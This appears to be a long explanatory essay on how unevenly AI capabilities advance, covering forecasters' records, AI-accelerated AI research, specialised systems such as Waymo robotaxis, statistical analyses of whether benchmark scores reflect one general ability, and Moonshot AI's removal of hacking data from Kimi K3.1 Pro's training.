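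Three of those five weaknesses are largely gone. Leading models now reason before they answer. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Models still lack long-term memory, which also keeps them from getting to know a company.

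That is a good record for two years, and it supports Dickens's view. It also fits Toner's argument about checking, because developers could score all three of the abilities that improved. Memory shows that a weakness can persist even when everyone in the industry knows about it and would profit from fixing it.

A rising score doesn't always mean that the underlying weakness has gone. Gemini 3 Pro beat the average person on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but these tested vision more narrowly than they seemed to. In October 2026, the much stronger GPT-6 Astra still failed almost half of a set of everyday visual questions that people nearly always get right.

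### Forecasters expected too little, at least on benchmarks

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts came closer but still underestimated progress. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. What they predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

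Even Todd's own forecasts, which were bolder than most, were much too low. On a forecasting panel in August 2025, he estimated that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94%, close to his 2030 figure, more than three years early. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53% a year earlier. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

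Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI reviewed a separate set of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. The median for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. The large errors in mathematics forecasts came mostly in 2026.

Todd's review contains little about AI's weak areas. It covers mathematics, programming, the length of software tasks, the share of work that people do with AI's help and the revenue of AI companies, but none of these measures judgement, everyday vision or physical work. Revenue is the broadest measure, since customers will pay for any useful ability, but a few strong abilities could account for most of it. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right.

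Cotra's forecasts are broader. In January 2026 she chose two tasks in each of five areas, one she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave a 20% chance. By mid-August, progress in mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, playing and designing games were a bit ahead, and video and logistics were roughly on track. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

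The logistics tasks are the closest to Toner's example of planning a child's summer. The easier one was to organise a birthday party for about twenty children, from the invitations to the piñata. Cotra thought that current models had every component skill, but she could find no clear case of one doing the whole job. The harder one was to organise a wedding with 100 guests, which she considered far off because agents lack the reliability and judgement for it. "On track" here means that agents have not managed the wedding, which was considered unlikely, and that it is still unclear whether they can manage the party, which was considered likely. Cotra acknowledges that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. Her results are some evidence that AI is progressing outside mathematics and code, but not that it is progressing equally fast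 there.

### The drop-in remote worker

Toner calls a chart in Aschenbrenner's essay the clearest example of expecting unevenness to disappear. The chart plots the growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. Along the line, Aschenbrenner labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 a smart high-school student. The line continues to an automated AI researcher or engineer, which he thought plausible by 2027.

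His date may prove nearly right. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The scale of school ages has held up less well, since no single level on it describes a model as uneven as GPT-6 Astra.

Aschenbrenner argued that while AI can do only part of a job, an employer has to redesign the work around it, which is slow and expensive. A system that could do everything a remote employee does would remove the need for this redesign, because the employer could treat it as a new hire. It would join the company's calls, read its documents, use its software and work alone for weeks to finish a project. Based on his forecast, Aschenbrenner thought such a worker might arrive before companies had finished adapting to the weaker systems. AI's economic value would then rise in a jump, and the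 years of adaptation would have been largely unnecessary.

The argument depends on AI closing every gap that matters in a job. If an agent handles most of the work, someone still has to do or supervise the rest, and the employer still has to reorganise. Even at OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's experience gives this view more support on local knowledge, which Toner thought would be hard to supply. Its agents are good at troubleshooting the company's internal research systems. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. However, much of what an agent needs for this work is presumably in code and written records, which is less true of the work in a university grants office.

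Toner accepts that something like a drop-in worker may eventually exist, but she doubts that it will come before less complete systems have transformed everything else. Until then, organisations that can rebuild their processes around those systems will gain the most, and new companies may find that easier than old ones. That would change who holds power by the time the last gaps close.

### How automated research could close the rest

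A further argument does not need AI to be good at most jobs first. It needs only one peak, in AI research itself:

1. Models are already good at writing code and running experiments, which make up much of AI research.
2. They speed up that research, so better models arrive sooner.
3. The better models take over more of the research, and progress accelerates again.
4. Automated researchers then work on whatever AI still does badly until no gaps remain.

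Aschenbrenner thought that millions of automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He expected robotics to take longer than desk work, but thought automated engineers would overcome the delay. Dickens relies on a version of the same argument when he writes that helping to develop better AI is one of the things AI does best today.

There is now good evidence for the early steps. METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR's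 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

If progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, and researchers directly speed up only the algorithms. Suppose that each normally contributes half. If the growth in computing power stays the same, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Better algorithms in turn take both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes for simplicity that the two matter equally:

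algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling algorithmic progress therefore takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Her range is 4 to 9, but she raises it to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, algorithms need to improve only 1.8 times as fast, and the same formula gives a labour speed-up of about 3. A tenfold speed-up also requires AI to help with almost all of the work. If a tenth of it still took as long as before, the rest would have to take no time at all.

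OpenAI's figures suggest that much research still needs people. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete without help doubled between March and October, but only to 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents' success rate at monitoring training runs was 79%, more than three times their rate at writing the software that runs trained models. These figures don't rule out Cotra's estimate, since an agent that needs some help can still save a lot of time, but they describe work that is far from fully automated. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

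### Can faster research repair any gap?

The loop can continue only if computing power and experiments don't become too scarce. Under the same assumptions, Cotra's formula implies that doubling the pace a second time would require algorithms to improve seven times as fast as they originally did, which would take 49 times the original labour. AI labour might grow that quickly, because developers can run more copies, but the copies use computing power too. OpenAI expects computing power to become a tighter limit and the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' effort. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check METR's finding, on which this part of the argument most depends.

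Data could be another limit. Aschenbrenner expected researchers to get around it by finding ways for models to learn more from less text, much as a student works slowly through a textbook and tries the exercises. That would help most with skills for which some text exists, but someone would still have to collect data on skills that people seldom write down.

The premise with the least support is that research can repair every kind of gap. METR's public estimate rests on an index of benchmark scores, so it shows faster progress on tasks with clear answers, where models were already strong. That progress could widen the gap with open-ended work for a time. Automated researchers also need to know when a repair has worked. They can test a new method for programming within hours, but a method for business strategy may take years to test, and without a good simulation, robots can't practise faster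 than the physical world allows. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in mid-2026 also showed little of the judgement needed to choose the right repair.

People can supply that judgement for now. Here too, human learning proves that better learning is possible, as Sutskever argues. A breakthrough in how models generalise could close many gaps at once, including some that nobody knows how to score. If faster research makes such a breakthrough more likely, the gaps could prove temporary even if researchers don't fix each weakness separately. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration in research compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

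Even on that schedule, the order in which abilities arrive would matter. Toner gives the example of using AI for safety research or for defence against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Someone who expects all abilities to rise together can wait for better models before starting. If the abilities needed for defence arrive even a few months later than those needed for attack, waiting could be a serious mistake.

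## The view that AI is many technologies advancing at different rates

Toner, Dickens and Aschenbrenner mostly discuss general-purpose models and what those models will learn next. Kerry and Mishra (2025) object to that starting point in *The myth of the monolith*, a Brookings Institution essay. They argue that "AI" is a loose name for many techniques, and that language models are only one of them. Other systems recognise images, control machines, forecast the weather or predict the shapes of proteins.

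Nearly all these systems are neural networks, and developers train them in broadly the same way. But they learn from different data, need different tests and do different kinds of harm when they fail. A weather model learns from past measurements, and forecasters know within days whether it was right. A driving system has to react within a fraction of a second, and its mistakes can kill. Kerry and Mishra conclude that progress in language models does not by itself drive progress in vision, robotics or health care, and they argue for sector-specific policy on those grounds.

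Another argument for this view is an analogy with evolution, in which vision emerged about 500 million years ago and language at most 200,000 years ago. The analogy is weak support because engineers don't have to follow the order of evolution and already train single models on both text and images.

### What a count of 20,000 tasks can show

The main evidence is a taxonomy that Kerry and Mishra built from Papers with Code, a website that recorded the best published results in machine learning. The data cover more than 20,000 tasks across hundreds of benchmarks, most of them from after 2015. Kerry and Mishra sorted the tasks into domains and subdomains and mapped how much research each attracts. The field is broad. Researchers compete at predicting molecular properties, sharpening low-resolution video and generating speech in several languages, as well as at answering questions in text.

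A list of tasks can't show how many technologies there are, because one model may hold the record on dozens of them. Translation from English into French and into German could count as two tasks even if the same model does both. The number of tasks also depends on how finely researchers divide their work, and it doesn't show how fast performance on each task is improving or how many people use the results.

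Funding also shapes the list. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) traces benchmarking to the 1980s, when the US government steered AI research towards measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest. The list is likely to omit tasks that no funder wanted to measure, whether or not AI can do them.

Some of the products that Kerry and Mishra cite as specialised are also less separate than they look. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and GraphCast, which forecasts weather, are clearly specialised. But the essay also lists Alibaba's Qwen models for coding and mathematics, which are variants of a general-purpose language model.

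### What sets the pace

The view that AI is many technologies would be more convincing if different kinds of system advanced at different rates for different reasons. Researchers can compare what limits each kind of system, even though they can't put a mathematics score and a crash rate on one scale.

Language models have improved fastest on tests, nearly mastering the FrontierMath benchmark in under two years. They benefit from plentiful text and from answers that can be checked automatically, and computing power is their main physical limit.

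Automated driving has grown more in scale than in measured skill. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 96% fewer intersection crashes than human drivers after 56 million driverless miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. The figure for injury crashes at intersections was still 96% after 271 million miles. Waymo's mileage more than doubled in nine months, from 127 million in September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), to 271.3 million in June 2026.

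Proving that a car is safe takes time because serious crashes are rare. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.21 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles. If a new system had the same rate λ, the chance of it driving *n* million miles without such a crash would be:

P(no serious crash) = e^(−λn)

That chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/λ, or 3/0.21 ≈ 14. So a developer would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to be 95% confident that its system was better than people, and any crash would raise the number of miles required. Fatal crashes are even rarer, and Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to compare them.

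Regulation adds delays. Before a company can apply to deploy cars, California requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, and ten times as much for heavy vehicles, according to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Waymo's fleet drives 50,000 miles in under three hours at its recent average, but approvals take much longer. One Waymo request to the CPUC, the state commission that sets conditions for charging fares in driverless cars, took from 28 January to 14 August, and Waymo filed a supplement in May, according to a letter from the commission (CPUC, 2026). According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies may test with a driver and six without, but only three have ever received a permit to deploy cars with no driver.

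Weather and protein models depend on measurements that scientists collected over decades. Forecasters can check a weather model's predictions every day, whereas checking a predicted protein structure takes laboratory work. Neither kind of model needs a permit to make predictions, but a medicine developed from a predicted protein structure still has to pass clinical trials.

General-purpose robots lack data most of all, because nobody has a record of physical movement comparable to the text on the internet. Yuke Zhu, who leads a robotics team at Nvidia, discussed this shortage at a conference in June 2026, according to 陈's *UT Austin朱玉可：人形机器人的数据困局怎么破？* (2026). One response is to learn from videos of people. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model trained on 50,000 hours of first-person video and then on robot data. On a standard test, it succeeded at 92% of tasks in tidy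 scenes, but at only 69% when it had trained on tidy scenes and was tested on varied ones. That is about four times the failure rate, and ordinary homes vary far more than a test does.

Robot sales are growing faster than this evidence of skill might suggest. Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues, where a robot may be worth buying as an attraction.

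### Waymo's strengths and weak spots

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for people, a reduction of 82%. The advantage varies greatly with the type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
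| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear collisions now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. This may reflect other drivers' behavior as much as the software's, because the figures include crashes regardless of fault, such as those in which someone drives into the back of a Waymo.

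The choice of human baseline matters here as it does for language models. Waymo's injury crash rate is 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco but only 65% lower in Los Angeles. Most of the difference comes from the human rates, which are 6.71 and 2.49 crashes per million miles. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86. The baseline also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but there are no good figures for how many miles they drive, which are needed to calculate their crash rate.

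An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the general result. It found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The reduction was 68% for all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, but that estimate is based on only 64 Waymo crashes. The institute couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't disclose their mileage.

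Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and the company's worst failures in 2026 happened on freeways. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The problem recurred, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. A day later, a Waymo used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were holding back traffic.

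On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's permit, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, so passengers in Phoenix, Miami and Austin lost them because of incidents in California.

Waymo also filed two recalls that each appear to cover all 4,488 of its cars. The recall over closed freeway lanes had no final remedy by the end of November, and for now the cars stay off freeways. The other recall, over hand signals, followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software for this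 problem before it filed the recall. But software fixes don't always work. Federal investigators are asking why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after an update that Waymo had described as the remedy.

Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The incidents still matter because an average over ordinary driving contains little information about roadworks and police gestures, which people handle fairly reliably. The cars also run the same software, so a flaw or a repair can affect thousands of them at once.

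Besides causing crashes, robotaxis add traffic that affects other road users, whether or not they ever ride in one. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, but that nearly half of the miles its cars now drive there are without a passenger.

### Are general-purpose models absorbing the rest?

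The best reply to Kerry and Mishra is that these technologies were separate but are merging, and their own essay contains some of the evidence. In a McKinsey survey, the gap between companies using any kind of AI and those using generative AI shrank from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 7 in 2024. Kerry and Mishra attribute this to generative tools taking over work such as medical imaging and fraud detection from specialised systems. But they still expect language models to serve mainly as a front end to specialised systems. The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities, because a company might report using generative AI whether it had replaced its older fraud detector or was using a chatbot to consult it.

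Robotics provides more direct evidence. Le Fil Robotique's *DeepCybo PhysBrain 1.5 obtient un score de 72,5 sur 28 benchmarks* (2026) describes a robot model built by extending Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model for text and images, to represent physical actions. The robot model therefore starts with what Qwen3-VL learned about objects and instructions. Fox's *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (2026) reports the robot company Figure's claim that its latest model can carry skills over to unfamiliar homes and objects, though a company's own demonstration is limited evidence of reliability.

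In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) went further and put a frontier model, GPT Astra, in charge of a humanoid robot. Such robots commonly have three layers: a general model that plans, a second model that turns plans into commands, and a controller that moves the body. Huh and colleagues removed the middle layer. GPT Astra received images from the robot's cameras, kept a memory of the room and chose from a library of skills such as walking to a place, picking something up or opening a drawer. After each action it received feedback and could change its plan. In a kitchen new to the system, and without extra training for that room, the robot tidied up coffee bags, threw out spoiled cartons and fetched medicine that had been out of view.

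Because the planning model is replaceable, this robot can benefit from better language models almost immediately. But GPT Astra did not take over the walking and grasping, which remained separate skills. The two demonstrations also do not show how often the system would succeed.

Poor everyday vision is another obstacle to a complete merger. GPT-6 Astra still can't reliably judge whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. A model with that weakness is a poor candidate to replace a dedicated driving system, even if it can explain every traffic law.

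The evidence from 2026 is therefore much stronger for shared starting points than for a single model that does everything. At least in robotics, this weakens Kerry and Mishra's claim that language models do not drive progress in other areas of AI. Their point about tests and risks still holds, because a robot needs physical safety tests whatever model it started from.

### Many systems, or one uneven model?

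People often confuse the claim that AI consists of many systems with the claim that a single model has uneven skills. The fact that robots lag behind chatbots supports only the first. The second needs evidence from within one model, such as the failures on seemingly similar problems that The Yale Review essay describes. Either claim could be true without the other. Waymo is an example of both, since it is separate from any chatbot and handles intersections much better than roadworks.

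If AI is many systems, a forecaster would have to study each industry separately, because the effects depend on which sectors and places have the data, machines and legal permission those systems need. Robotaxis can take work from drivers in the cities where they operate, while a driver elsewhere may see no change, however well language models do at mathematics.

A single model with uneven capabilities affects every occupation that uses it, taking over some tasks within a job and leaving others to people. A lawyer and a programmer, for example, may both hand over drafting and keep the decisions that require judgement. How well the model's high score on one task predicts its success on another is then a statistical question.

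If many robot makers converge on the same general-purpose starting model, an improvement to its vision could help robots in warehouses, hospitals and homes at about the same time. An error in the model that the makers' own training failed to remove could also appear in all three.

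## Do test scores show one ability or many?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, even when the benchmarks seem to have little in common. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people's mental test scores and proposed that a single underlying ability, *g*, was responsible. If something similar underlies AI models' scores, strengthening it improves a model at everything, and most gaps should close without targeted work. If not, each gap will need its own data and training.

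### Correlation, components and factors

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It runs from 1, when they rise together in perfect proportion, through 0, when they are unrelated, to −1, when one falls as the other rises. To calculate it, a researcher converts each score into a z-score, multiplies each model's two z-scores and averages the products:

r = (1/N) · Σ (aᵢ · bᵢ)

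Here *a* and *b* are model *i*'s z-scores on the two benchmarks, measured from the average model. (The jaggedness index measures from the average person instead.) A rank correlation applies the same formula to the models' positions in a ranking.

Scores on two tests can be highly correlated without any shared ability. This could happen if four developers each released one model in 2025 and another in 2026, and trained translation and chess separately, so that neither skill helped the other.

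| Developer | Translation, 2025 | Chess, 2025 | Translation, 2026 | Chess, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 80 | 80 |

Within either year the correlation is 0, because models that translate well are no more likely than the others to play chess well. Across all eight models it is 0.8, because the 2026 models are better at both. They are better only because developers spent another year on each skill, but someone who saw only the eight pairs of scores might infer a single ability.

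Principal component analysis extends this to many benchmarks. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, which is the first principal component. The second component is the weighted sum that accounts for most of what is left. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, and *r* is not negative, then:

first component's share = (1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

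For the eight models above, the share is (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 90%. If a researcher subtracts each year's average from the scores, *r* drops to 0 and the share drops to 50%, the minimum for two benchmarks. With twelve unrelated benchmarks, the share would be 8%.

Factor analysis starts from an assumption about where scores come from. In its simplest form, each score is the sum of a hidden ability and something specific to the benchmark:

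score of model *i* on benchmark *b* = λ_b · Fᵢ + uᵢ_b

F is the model's level of the hidden ability, or factor. The loading λ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor, and *u* is the part of the score that no other benchmark shares. When nearly every benchmark has a sizeable loading on the same factor, researchers call it a general factor. Researchers usually report its share as a percentage of the common variance (the variation that benchmarks share), so it is not comparable with a principal component's share of all the variation.

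Both methods can produce as many components or factors as a researcher wants, but most of them are noise. Parallel analysis is a common way to decide how many to keep. It repeats the calculation on random numbers and keeps only the components larger than those the random numbers produce.

### What Epoch AI found

Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Models therefore rank almost as similarly on a mathematics test and a coding test as they do on two mathematics tests.

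This agreement is the basis for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* sets out the formula, in which a model's score depends on its capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and the benchmark's steepness α:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

With α = 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A model 2 units above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model 1 unit below it scores 27%. Epoch AI fits the values for all models and benchmarks together, which lets it compare models that have no benchmarks in common.

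Like an IQ score, the index depends on which tests go into it. If researchers add many difficult coding benchmarks, models that are especially good at coding will rank higher. The index began to rise faster in mid-2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around the same time, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from the new tests.

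Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component accounts for about half the variation between models. Its main weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath problems to 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions. A model with a high value on this component therefore does well on most of the tests.

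The second component is much weaker, only about as large as the threshold for random data. It has positive weights on agentic tasks such as using a computer or playing the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights on visual tasks and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, while GPT-5 was among the five lowest. Epoch AI therefore named it "Claudiness" and linked it to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. The models tested were from 2024 and 2025, and the label no longer fits Claude well, given Claude Fable 5.2's work on Fermat's Last Theorem.

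### Two explanations for the same scores

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which most scores would rise together. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can improve models only by raising it. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities that each take separate work, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

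Benchmark scores look much the same whether the contingent view or the deep view is right. The translation and chess example describes a contingent world, yet its first component accounts for 90% of the variation, much more than the half that Epoch AI found in real data. The history of AI doesn't settle the matter either. AlphaGo, which was better than any person at Go and could do nothing else, fits the contingent view. But early large language models were trained to predict ordinary web text and beat specialised programs at many language tasks that nobody had trained them for, which fits the deep view.

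Epoch AI counts the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics. The large sums developers spend on practice tasks for particular industries may be stronger evidence, because much of that spending would be unnecessary in a deep world. But specialised practice may also improve other skills, as it did in the training experiments in *Where and What to Reward?*.

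The two worlds lead to different forecasts. In a contingent world, all abilities can keep improving, but only while developers pay to improve each one, so a fall in investment would slow progress in all of them. Skills that nobody pays to improve would stay weak in a contingent world but would improve anyway in a deep one.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about why test scores correlate. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes the general factor, *g*, as a statistical summary from *g* as a cause. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without a single general ability, because different tests may draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities.

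### How much is due to release dates?

Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmark scores tend to be higher when the models span many years. A 2019 model would score below a 2025 one on almost any test. The ranking of models released within a few months of each other is more likely to change from test to test.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured the effect using data from a public leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The data, captured on 6 July 2026, covered 548 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Zhu kept twelve benchmarks and the 421 configurations with enough scores, but the main results depend on the only 96 configurations with scores on all twelve. Zhu set the hypotheses and the thresholds they had to meet before starting the analysis.

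The benchmarks ranked the models similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. For twelve benchmarks that all correlate at this level, the formula above gives a first component that explains 81% of the total variance, and Zhu found 79.4%. Parallel analysis kept only one factor. A single factor accounts for all the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three to see how dominant the largest was. It accounted for 74.5% of the common variance.

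A curve fitted to the models' release dates explains about half the variation in their levels of this dominant factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu then subtracted a fitted time trend from each benchmark's scores and repeated the factor analysis, much as subtracting the yearly averages removed the false connection between translation and chess. The dominant factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%.

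That fall just missed the 15 points Zhu had predicted, and Zhu reported the prediction as failed. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the fall was 24.1 points. Adjusting for date removes real progress along with any coincidence of timing, because newer models really are better.

Even so, most of the dominant factor remained, whereas in the toy example it disappeared. Models released at about the same time still seem to differ mainly in how good they are overall. This is some evidence for the deep view, but it is also consistent with the contingent view, since a rich developer can outspend a poor one on every skill in the same month.

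Model size may matter in a similar way. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied openly available models of known size and found that the dominant factor in their scores apparently reflected their size. According to Zhu, correcting for size lowered the average correlation in that data from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu used release dates instead because most developers of frontier models do not publish their models' sizes.

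### A second dimension without a clear name

Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks are economic, meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks that take many steps with software tools. Companies that choose models by these scores have reason to care whether the four measure anything separate. Zhu looked for an economic factor, on which these four would have high loadings and the other eight would not. After adjusting for date, Zhu found no sign of a separate economic ability, because parallel analysis again kept only one factor.

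A prediction test gave a different result. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Their average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. Using the factors reduced the squared error by 3.7% of the benchmark's variance (95% interval 1.9% to 5.5%). The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks and uncertain for the fourth. It also appeared with two, four or five factors, but it reversed with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

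The two results are compatible because parallel analysis with only 96 configurations can miss a small second factor that a prediction test can detect as a modest gain. The three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information is not specifically about economic work. The scores probably have more than one dimension, but nobody has shown what the smaller ones are.

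The number of abilities a study finds depends partly on its method. Zhu cites one study that found three factors among 29 models and another that used a more permissive rule and found eight among 60. A single index gives a good first impression of a model, but someone choosing between two recent models should also look at the benchmarks closest to their own work.

### Is the general factor getting weaker?

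Krakauer argues that models share a general factor but are becoming more specialised. His data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. For the 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, the first component accounts for 90% of the variation, or 77% after he removes the time trend. As in Zhu's data, release dates explain some, but not most, of the pattern.

Krakauer then divides the models into generations and analyses four benchmarks within each. The first component's share falls from 92% for the eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% for the next seven, and to 64% for the four released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Four models are too few to show how four benchmarks are related, and Krakauer calls the result provisional. Ceiling effects could also cause the fall, because when every model scores close to full marks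 on a benchmark, the remaining differences are mostly noise.

His other evidence is the correlations between benchmarks that remain after he removes the first component. Seven of the ten are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he interprets this as specialisation that the general factor had hidden. But the first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. When that is true and the five benchmarks' remaining scores have similar spreads, the average correlation is about −0.25 whether or not the models specialise. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with writing short programs (0.53).

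### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking data

A more direct way to tell the deep and contingent worlds apart is to change a model's training and see which abilities change. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, did something close to this before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026.

Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was relatively weak at hacking when the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI tested it. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain the weakness. If so, K3 could have picked up the abilities shown in those answers without learning hacking skills that rarely appeared in them,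 which would support the contingent view.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields at once. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model's hacking skill rose steadily during this later training, although nobody had deliberately trained for it. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Because anyone would be able to download the finished model, the company removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

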